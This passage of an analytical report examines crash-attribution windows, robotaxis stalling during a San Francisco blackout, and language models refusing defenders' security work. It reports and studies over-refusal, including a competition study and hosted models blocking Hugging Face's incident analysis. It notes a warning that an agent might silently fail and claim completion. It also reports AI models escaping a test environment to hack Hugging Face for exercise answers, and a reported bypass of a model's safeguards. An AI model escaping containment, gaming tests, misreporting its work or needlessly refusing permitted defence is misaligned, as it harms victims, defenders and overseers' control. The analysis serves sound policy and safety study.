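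None of the three measures is designed to record a car that should have stopped and did not. In November 2026, the state barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo emphasised that there were no injuries or collisions. A car can drive into a work zone without braking hard, becoming immobilised or crashing. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when an automated car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the department, but an officer has to see the violation.

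Some services fall outside the reporting system. Tesla's paid rides in California run under the same kind of permit as a limousine company's, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. That permit requires none of the safety reporting that applies to Waymo. The distinction is legally defensible because a human driver supervises the car, but the public has no comparable record of how often those drivers have to step in.

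### How long after a handover does a crash still count?

Crash counts need an attribution window, which defines how recently the system must have been in use for a crash to count as the system's. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, starts the window 30 seconds before the crash and closes it when the crash ends. Trying to switch the system on during the window counts as use, even if the car rejected the attempt. For Level 2 driver assistance, companies must report such a crash only if it also killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For Level 3 and above, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle was towed away, and many that only damaged property.

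In May 2026 NHTSA considered comments on the order and kept the 30-second window. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the window allows for the time a handover takes and for "potential mode confusion", in which a driver is wrong about whether the automation is on. The 111 accidental disengagements in NHTSA's Autopilot inquiry are the kind of case the window is meant to cover.

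Tesla uses a window of five seconds in its own safety statistics, and counts crashes in which an airbag inflated. The rules give different results for three invented crashes involving a Tesla with driver assistance:

| Crash | NHTSA's order | Tesla's statistics |
|---|---|---|
| The system switches off 2 seconds before the car hits a barrier, and the airbags inflate | Reportable | Counted |
| The system steers towards a closed lane. The driver takes over, swerves back and hits another car 12 seconds later, and the airbags inflate | Reportable | Not counted against the system |
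| With the system on, the car brakes hard for a shadow. The driver behind swerves into a wall and goes to hospital, but nothing touches the Tesla | Reportable if Tesla learns that its car may have contributed | Not counted |

Five seconds is long enough to include the last-second disengagements that drew attention to Autopilot, but short for a handover that goes wrong more slowly. Drivers in simulators take 2.7 seconds on average just to resume control, which leaves little more than two seconds for everything they do next. The third crash shows that a rule based on airbags in the Tesla also misses people the car never touched. NHTSA's definition of a crash, by contrast, includes cases in which the car allegedly contributed by steering or braking without touching anyone.

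A longer window brings in crashes that have nothing to do with the system. NHTSA requires a report of a serious enough crash even if the driver switched off the assistance on leaving a motorway and was hit 25 seconds later by another car running a red light. This does little harm when investigators use the reports to decide which crashes to examine, but it would be unfair to treat every report as a software failure. Even a 30-second window can be too short, because it would miss a crash that happens 40 seconds after a car hands over to its driver in thickening fog.

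### Why the federal count is not a scorecard

NHTSA estimates that its crash-reporting order will produce about 3,700 reports a year about Level 2 systems and 5,400 about Level 3 and above. Level 2 cars are far more common on American roads, so the higher total for Level 3 and above mainly reflects broader reporting rules for those cars. The order does not collect mileage, so calculating crash rates requires data from elsewhere. In 2026, NHTSA declined requests to add mileage and near misses, describing the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects. The order does this well, since reports about Level 2 systems have contributed to numerous investigations.

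The 2025 version of the order also removed some evidence about cautious stops. If another vehicle hits a stationary driverless car and causes damage of $1,000 or less, the company no longer has to report the crash unless it meets one of the criteria for serious crashes. NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a collision even when the car is stationary, but found that reports of minor bumps seldom contained anything it could act on. Those reports might have been more useful to a researcher studying how often a sudden stop surprises the drivers behind.

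### Tesla's figures and the 2026 criticisms

Companies fill the gap in the federal count with their own statistics. Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using Full Self-Driving was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk used a chart to claim "85% less crashes". On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) drew on a Reuters investigation from May.

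One criticism is that Tesla counted its own crashes with airbag deployments but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. As an invented example, suppose ordinary drivers have three tow-away crashes per ten million miles and airbags inflate in one of them. A system with one airbag crash per ten million miles would look three times as safe as those drivers, even though it was equally safe. The senators pointed out that federal data on airbag crashes were available. They also objected that Tesla compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and lacks many modern safety features.

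The short window can distort even a comparison between Teslas. In another invented example, cars with the system on and cars driven by hand cover the same distance. Ten crashes happen with the system on or within five seconds of its switching off, four happen between 5 and 30 seconds after it switches off, and 20 have no connection with it. A five-second window counts the four crashes as hand-driven, so the system appears to reduce crashes by 58 per cent, from 24 to 10. With a 30-second window, the apparent reduction is 30 per cent, from 20 to 14. The true figure depends on how many of the four crashes the system helped to cause, which can't be determined from the counts alone.

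The letter also notes that Tesla's figures rely on data its cars transmit, and that a severe crash may destroy the transmitter. Tesla's safety report acknowledges that damage and poor mobile coverage can prevent the company from capturing some events. These gaps matter little in comparisons between Teslas if transmitters fail equally often in all of them, but they matter more in comparisons with national data, which do not depend on a car's transmitter.

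Tesla says the five-second rule in its published method keeps its statistics conservative because it includes crashes that happen after the system has switched off. The rule is more conservative than counting only crashes in which the system was still on. But it does not address the objection about mismatched crash types, which could affect the statistics more than the window does.

The senators wanted NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet sizes and incidents that didn't involve a crash, including sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles. That would go well beyond what the agency had agreed to three weeks earlier.

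### Who takes the blame

Courts and the public also have to decide whom to hold responsible after a handover, and the obvious candidate is the person who was nominally in control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame despite having had little real control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447.

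An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognise her as a pedestrian. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the safety driver took the wheel about 0.02 seconds before the car hit her. This counts as a crash of the automated system whether the rule is that the system was engaged within 5 seconds of impact or within 30. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and did not charge Uber.

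The driver in Tempe had been looking at a phone and could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. Making drivers liable also gives them a reason to pay attention. Elish's argument is strongest when the operator could not have done better, as when a car hands over control less than a second before a crash. In the Tempe case, it is a reason to ask why Uber relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

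The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle in advance who is responsible. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If the car issues a take-over request (a "transition demand"), the immunity continues for a set transition period. When the period ends, the person has a driver's legal responsibilities again, even if they have not taken the wheel. The car must give them enough time to prepare and must be able to deal safely with their failure to respond.

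The transition period in British law protects a driver from blame for a crash one second after the car demands that they take over, unlike the ordinary rule for Level 2 cars. Its fairness depends on its length, because the same deadline applies to someone watching the road and someone who has just woken up. Suppose a car allows ten seconds and crashes 15 seconds after the demand, with the driver steering for the last five. British law would hold the driver responsible for how they drove in those five seconds, while NHTSA's rule would still count the crash as involving the system. Both answers can be right, because a court has to judge what the driver did and a safety regulator needs to know whether the handover made the crash more likely.

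## Driverless cars that stop in the road

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over. When its software is unsure what to do, the car can carry on, request advice from a person elsewhere, or stop. It often stands still until the advice arrives, which causes little trouble if that takes a few seconds. One evening in December 2025, so many cars in San Francisco requested advice that some waited for minutes in the middle of traffic, and firefighters and dispatchers had to deal with them.

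### What a car does while it waits

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies how they use remote assistance. According to its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), remote staff generally give guidance or approval, for example by confirming that a car may cross a junction, while the software steers and brakes. Tesla is an exception, since its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

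Several companies said that a car that cannot reach its remote staff in time often falls back to a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off to the side of the road. The car needs working software to do this. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 failure in a Pony.ai test car. A diagnostic check apparently mistook a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's position and shut the automation down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

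A car that waits for advice may not pull over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. A Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition on its own, and Smith has urged SAE International for four years to set a minimum standard for what counts as one.

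### How a queue forms

If one traffic light fails, it makes sense for a car to request confirmation from a person before crossing. Other drivers may not be taking turns, and the person can check the scene in a few seconds. These requests become a problem when a whole district loses power, because every car then needs confirmation from the same few people.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 cars share a team of assistants who can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car makes one request per hour of driving, or about 13 a minute for the fleet, and an assistant is nearly always free. If requests double, the team still keeps up. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car makes a request after every ten minutes of driving. With all 800 cars driving, that would be 80 requests a minute, twice what the team can answer, so a backlog builds up. It stops growing only because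 waiting cars make no new requests. It levels off when 400 cars are driving and 400 are waiting, with each waiting ten minutes for an answer.

In this example, twice the usual number of requests has almost no effect, while six times the usual number leaves half the fleet standing still. A company that had only been through small outages would have had little warning of this. The example leaves out the congestion that stopped cars cause. Congestion creates more confusing situations, and so more requests.

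Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the San Francisco photographs were blocking other robotaxis. A blocked car can't move even after an assistant answers its request, so assistants who answer requests strictly in order will waste some of their time. He suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain. This was speculation, and Waymo has not confirmed it.

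### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The timeline below combines PG&E's times, as reported by Smart Cities Dive, with Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Some traffic lights are out. Waymo's cars cross these junctions without notable problems, according to the company. |
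| 13:09 | PG&E's "significant outage" begins. |
| About 15:00 | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers. Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number. Some cars wait at dark junctions. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or call them back. |
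| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out. |

City officials give a different account of the afternoon. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes also asks remote assistance for confirmation. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The company had introduced the confirmation step "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was small, and the step had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many requests came at once that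 they created a backlog.

Waymo at first would not say how many cars had stopped, and a company representative cited trade secrets when officials asked on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo voluntarily released the figure three weeks later, and several people have misquoted it since. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Senator Dave Cortese's office also refers to approximately 1,500 vehicles in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

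Waymo's filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 p.m., but does not give the number of different cars that stopped. Only 829 Waymo cars had driven in the area during that time, so some must have stopped more than once.

More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. This fits SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals. Under the definition of vehicle immobilisation that California adopted four months later, only the stops that needed a retrieval could count, so a company would not have to report the other 1,500 or so.

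Waymo points out that not all the stops were at dark signals. Some cars were stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. The total therefore overstates how often caution at a dark signal held up traffic. But it also excludes every stop under two minutes and does not show how long the longest stops lasted. Even if every stop had lasted only two minutes, the cars would have been stationary for a combined 53 hours.

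### What happened to the people around the cars

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. SFCTA does not report whether the delays injured anyone.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. The backlog that had stopped the cars therefore also delayed the people trying to get them out of the way. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo's management directly and, according to Carroll, got through almost at once.

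Accounts differ on how many of the stalled cars emergency crews had to move. Waymo knew of two that crews had moved by hand, and SFCTA says there were at least two. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Carroll said crews had to move many of them. Carroll called the city's role "a default roadside assistance" for the company and said it could delay responses to people in danger. Waymo's representatives agreed at the hearing that companies rely too much on emergency crews to remove their cars.

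Waymo did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service, partly because of its passengers. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said the company wanted riders to reach their destinations. Continuing the trips protected riders from being left on a dark street, but it kept more cars in the area while the backlog grew.

Waymo apologised at the hearing, and Cooper said the company "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps". "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," he said, as quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo had been less apologetic in its January filing, where it said that its cars had dealt with dark signals successfully in the vast majority of cases and that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules.

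Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can react earlier. It can also now mark a region as blacked out. Cars that meet a dark signal in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the invented example above, halving the requests would clear the backlog as well as doubling the staff would, and it would be much cheaper.

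### Whether the stops prevented collisions

Some of the stops may have prevented collisions. Dark junctions are confusing for everyone, and Waymo mentions in its filing that other drivers behaved erratically that evening. But no published figure shows how many collisions the cars avoided by waiting. Waymo opened its evidence at the hearing with its favourable overall crash record, which doesn't show this either.

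The 1,593 stops would have prevented at least one collision on average only if setting off without waiting caused a collision at least once in about every 1,600 cases. The rate could be that high, though it would be terrible for ordinary driving, because the cars were supposed to wait only when the software was unsure. The severity of the collision also matters, since getting an ambulance through 40 minutes earlier would justify a scraped bumper but not a cyclist's death.

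This defence justifies the request for confirmation better than it justifies the long wait. A person who replies after ten seconds can check the junction as well as one who replies after ten minutes, and the extra time only adds to the traffic behind. With enough staff, Waymo could have kept the check and avoided most of the obstruction.

The software change may eventually show how useful the check was. In the next large outage, Waymo's cars will cross dark signals without confirmation. If remote staff had been preventing many collisions there, the collision rate should rise; if it stays the same, most of the waiting in December achieved nothing. One outage would probably produce too few collisions to tell, though.

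Remote staff can also make mistakes. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. All seven companies had told the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

### What the companies would not disclose

To prevent a backlog, a company has to know how often its cars request help and how many people are available to answer, but outsiders don't know either figure. All seven companies that Markey questioned in February 2026 (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo also declined to say what its ratio of remote staff to cars was, how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

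It did say that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all 70 had worked only on the outage, each would have had about 12 cars to cover in the affected area. That many assistants may be plenty on a normal day, when few cars need help at the same moment.

Markey's office looked at where remote staff work and how quickly signals reach them. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The one-way delay between car and assistant averages 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American staff and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility reported a worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

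These delays could matter for a moving car, which at 30 mph (48 km/h) travels more than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, so an assistant sees a slightly outdated scene. For a car stopped at a dark junction, a quarter of a second hardly matters compared with the wait for an assistant to become free. The latency figures don't include that wait. Hiring only American assistants would have done little to help San Francisco in December if there had been just as few of them.

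In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) acknowledged that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. That is fair, and it is a reason to want the missing figures, because a backup that works for 20 cars but fails for 400 is much less useful in an emergency than it looks on an ordinary day.

### Stopping too readily and failing to stop

Driverless cars were causing problems for emergency crews well before the power cut. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority complained to the state about driverless cars that had stopped unexpectedly in traffic for anything from minutes to hours, according to the California Assembly's paper. Most of the reports came from late-night 911 calls, so they probably covered only a fraction of the stops. In August 2023 Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with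 a fire engine. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

On 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to every developer of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, which means roughly that the system's design cannot cope with the situation. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions.

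The letter treats all of these as one problem, but they have different causes. A car that waits at a dark signal until a person replies is being cautious, while a car that drives past a row of flares has failed to recognise a hazard. Both can leave a fire engine stuck behind a robotaxi, so the difference matters little to crews on the scene. It matters to engineers because making cars more decisive helps in the first case and could make the second worse.

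In several of the known incidents, the car failed to recognise a scene or to obey an instruction to stay away from it. At the March hearing, a deputy fire chief described a Waymo that had entered an area it was supposed to avoid, and a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that another Waymo tried to get round highway patrol cars on a San Francisco freeway in November 2026. Stopping more readily might have helped in both cases.

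Other incidents are harder to classify because, without the vehicle's data, outsiders can't tell why the car stopped. KTVU described a video of a Waymo blocking a street that crews were trying to use during a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. In August 2025, according to Cortese's office, a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California, and a highway patrol officer needed about half an hour to get into it and move it. Such a car may have stopped because its software detected something it could not interpret, or because the software had not detected the emergency at all.

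NHTSA said it would meet the companies by the end of July to hear their solutions, and did not ask for public replies. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reported that Waymo declined to comment on the letter and that the agency had not opened a formal investigation. In March, Waymo had told San Francisco that it was giving its hotline staff more training and setting up a triage system to handle the most urgent problems first. These measures should help to move a car that is already in the way, but they do less to stop one that is about to drive into a fire scene.

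### Who pays for a blocked street

Until recently, companies bore little of the cost of a badly placed stop. Writing for an association of California cities, Conklin (2026) pointed out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that state law did not require companies to send anyone to a car blocking the road. If they didn't, local emergency staff might have to clear it themselves. Smith describes these staff as effectively subsidising the industry.

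Texas has required commercial operators to hold a state authorisation since 28 May 2026. According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicle Application System* (2026), a company must certify that its cars can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and that the state police have received its plan for dealing with emergency crews. The first requirement does not specify where the car must stop, which was Smith's complaint about the term. Members of the public can report dangerous cars, but The Dallas Express reported that the department is unlikely to act unless the behaviour could cause serious injury or death. That test might cover a car blocking an ambulance, but probably not one that holds up a street for an hour.

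California went further with a law known as SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from July 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), allows courts to impose two penalties:

| Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| The company does not immediately send a technician when a car is blocking traffic or an emergency official requests one, or breaks a related duty | $5,000 per violation |
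| A car obstructs or interferes with an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician | $10,000 per car |

The second penalty covers cars that drive into an emergency scene as well as cars that stop in front of one, so a company can't avoid it just by making its cars less cautious. But the 30 minutes begin when the official requests a technician. The 40-minute delay in San Francisco would have exceeded the limit if the crew behind the ambulance had made that request at once, but not if they had first spent 15 minutes trying to move the car themselves. An official who is still on hold may not have made a request yet. To prevent that, a separate California rule has required companies since July 2026 to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds.

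The penalties are also small. Three cars directly hindered emergency services during the power cut, and if all three had exceeded the limit, the larger penalty would have totalled at most $30,000. A court may take into account circumstances beyond the company's control, and Waymo could plausibly argue that a city-wide power cut was one.

Other parts of the law deal with the backlog more directly. Companies must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request, unless a wider phone network failure prevents it. They must also tell local dispatchers where their cars are when a shared fault affects much of a fleet. The state will publish figures on each company's responses every quarter, which could embarrass a slow company more than a fine would.

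An earlier version of the bill required at least one remote worker for every three cars, or about 276 people for the 829 cars in the affected area. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that this ratio was unrelated to how often cars request help. The objection is sound, since most of those people would have had nothing to do on a normal day. The enacted law drops the ratio and requires a fast response instead. A company can meet that standard by hiring more people or by building cars that need help less often, but the second approach is safe only if the cars can distinguish a dark traffic light from a police blockade.

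## Refusals to security teams under attack

Security staff increasingly use language models to investigate break-ins, and the material they need help with looks much like an attack. When a model declines to examine it, the provider avoids the risk of assisting a criminal, but the security team has to work without the model's help while an intruder may still be in its systems. The team is under time pressure, like a driver who suddenly has to take over from an automated system, although it usually has hours or days instead of seconds.

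### Why defence looks like attack

To remove an unfamiliar program running on a company's server, an administrator needs to know what it does, how it restarts and which passwords it has copied. Someone who wanted to improve the program would need the same explanation. Hardening a system, which means closing weaknesses in its settings, starts with a list of those weaknesses that would be just as useful to an intruder. The records of a break-in contain the intruder's own commands, so anyone who gives them to a chatbot is submitting real attack instructions.

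Defenders and attackers differ in whether they are responsible for the system and what they intend to do, but the text of a request rarely shows either. Providers call work that could serve both "dual use" and limit it in two ways. They train the model to decline, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block requests that look dangerous. The user gets no help in either case, but better training of the model would not help someone whom a classifier had blocked.

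### Student defenders and three models from 2024

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate security work. It analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Software counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined outright, deflected the question or gave only generic guidance. By this count, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent.

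The software searched replies for set phrases, one of which was "potentially malicious", so it would have counted a complete and useful answer about blocking potentially malicious traffic as a refusal. To check the software, three of the researchers read 200 replies. They labelled 35 per cent as refusals by majority vote, while the software labelled 50 per cent. The two methods agreed on 80 per cent of the replies, so the software flagged about 35 replies that were not refusals and missed about 5 that were.

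Campbell and colleagues describe the 200 replies as a random sample, but a random sample should have contained about 24 flagged replies, not 100, and they do not explain the difference. Perhaps they deliberately took half the sample from the flagged replies. If so, the same error rates give a rough correction for the whole dataset:

| Type of request | Refused, as reported | Refused, after the rough correction |
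|---|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% | about 12% |
| System hardening | 43.8% | about 31% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% | about 26% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% | about 19% |
| Incident response | 18.9% | about 16% |
| Log analysis | 0% | about 5% |

Correcting for the software's errors hardly changes the overall refusal rate, because the refusals it missed among the many unflagged replies offset its false alarms. The highest rates fall considerably, but the tasks stay in the same order. The correction assumes that the software was equally unreliable for every task, which is doubtful because answers about malware are especially likely to contain the word "malicious".

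Models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing a word associated with attacks, compared with 11.2 per cent of the others. They also refused more often when students said they had authorisation, for example by mentioning the competition (21.8 per cent compared with 11.6 per cent). Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a statement may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate it with people trying to trick them. Another possible explanation is that students mainly explained themselves when their requests sounded dangerous, but a further test on the same tasks suggests that the statements themselves contributed to the refusals.

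Some of these comparisons use very few requests. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack-related word, and about ten contained both such a word and a statement of authorisation. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50 per cent for requests with both, therefore probably represents about five refusals.

The researchers also trained a program to predict which requests models would refuse. It ranked a refused request above an answered one 83 per cent of the time when given a numerical summary of each request's meaning, and 57 per cent when told only whether each request contained attack-related words and whether it stated authorisation. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The researchers conclude that models react more to how closely a request resembles harmful material than to particular words. That is plausible, but a summary of the whole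 request contains much more information than two yes-or-no labels, so it would probably predict refusals better whatever their cause.

Not every refusal was a clear mistake. One request in the paper was for a team-training tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. The training may be legitimate, but the tool would work equally well for an attacker.

The study also does not show whether the refusals did any harm. Campbell and colleagues announce a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but they give no result. A student who met a refusal could turn to a teammate, a manual or another model, but the researchers did not track what students did next. An automated defender may have fewer alternatives. Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent protecting a network could fail silently after a refusal and report that it had finished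 the job, though they did not test one. Because all three models date from 2024, the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models refuse.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later identified the attacker as a combination of its own models, which it had been testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the exercises.

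According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent's recorded actions ran from Thursday 9 July to Monday 13 July, and the last came after the security team had cut off its network access. Staff then needed to know what it had touched. The agent had taken about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which led nowhere, and the company called reconstructing them by hand "impractical" in its timeline, as excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

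Staff therefore turned to AI, first using leading models that run on their providers' computers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The analysis meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. In a later timeline, the company identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

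The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no provider can block their requests. With its help, staff reconstructed the order of events, listed the passwords and keys that the agent had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

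In the student competition, the software had found no refusals at all for log analysis. The difference may be due to what people submitted. A student might only have asked how to search a log, whereas Hugging Face submitted thousands of an attacker's actual commands. The models and safeguards Hugging Face used were also two years newer.

### What the blocked requests cost

The disclosure does not include how much time the team lost before it switched models, but the blocked requests probably did little to delay removing the intruder. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, and the agent's recorded activity had ended by Monday afternoon. Part of the evidence was in logs from a computer outside the company that the agent had used as a base. Staff retrieved those logs while they were stopping the intrusion, according to the timeline excerpt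 quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), so they could not have analysed them much sooner.

Slow detection seems to have delayed the response more than the refusals did. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts had too low a priority and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Much of the attack took place on a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

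The refusals could have done more harm after the intruder had gone, because stolen passwords and keys work until someone replaces them. The agent had disguised its traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that staff recovered by decoding it with GLM-5.2. Without a model willing to do this work, they might have overlooked the rest for days.

A company can also protect itself by replacing more than it has to. Hugging Face began replacing its secrets more broadly as a precaution. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because leftover code from the exercises was indistinguishable from real malware, according to Rob T. Lee, co-author of an industry post-mortem, writing for SANS, a security-training organisation. Rebuilding on that scale makes a gap in the analysis less dangerous, but it is expensive and disruptive.

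The refusals probably delayed Hugging Face by some hours and forced a hurried change of tools. The company was unusually well placed to switch, since its business is built on open models and it had the machines and staff to run a large one. A hospital with the same logs might have had to wait for outside specialists. The switch also had an advantage, because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company's own systems.

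Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders during an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models and has opposed restrictions on them. In its written disclosure, the company was more restrained. It described the experience as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

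### The case for refusing

A provider sees only an account and some text, so it can't tell whether a log comes from the user's own servers or a rival's, and an attacker can easily claim to be a security researcher. If attackers make that claim more often than defenders do, the claim is evidence of an attack, and there is some reason for a model to become more cautious in response. But this is unfair to honest users, especially those who have been told to explain their purpose.

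The attack on Hugging Face is also indirect evidence for safeguards. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left out the classifiers used in its public products, to measure the most the models could do. The models then broke into another company. They might not have attempted it with the usual safeguards, but OpenAI has not described a matching run with the safeguards on, so the size of the effect is unknown.

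Evidence from ordinary criminal use is weaker. According to Forlini, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. In July the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack. These cases show why governments care about safeguards and that some attackers succeed despite them. Neither they nor the competition study shows how many attacks the safeguards prevented, since all the requests in the study came from defenders.

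A simple calculation shows what such evidence would have to establish. Let f be the share of blocked requests that come from attackers, and d the chance that a block actually stops an attacker, who may have other tools. Let H be the harm that the attacker would have done and C the cost of a block to a defender. Blocking lowers total harm when

f × d × H > (1 − f) × C.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 per cent of blocked requests come from attackers and that a block stops one attacker in ten. For blocking to be worthwhile, the harm from an attack (H) must then be at least 990 times the cost of blocking a defender (C). If a block costs a defender an hour's work worth $100, the threshold is $99,000 of damage per attack, which a serious break-in could easily exceed. If the delay lets an intruder copy a database worth $1 million, the threshold is $990 million. A safeguard that is sensible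 under normal conditions can therefore be harmful during an emergency.

The spread of open-weight models lowers both d and C, because attackers and defenders who can run a model such as GLM-5.2 lose little when a hosted model refuses. But running such a model takes suitable hardware and skill, and a well-resourced criminal group may have more of both than a small company's IT department. Refusals matter most when the hosted model is much better than any model a user could download.

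### Access for verified defenders

A provider can reduce the conflict by checking in advance who its users are. Among checked users, f should be much lower, so the provider can block less. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such schemes. Providers can also train models to give partial help where they would otherwise refuse, which requires no identity check.

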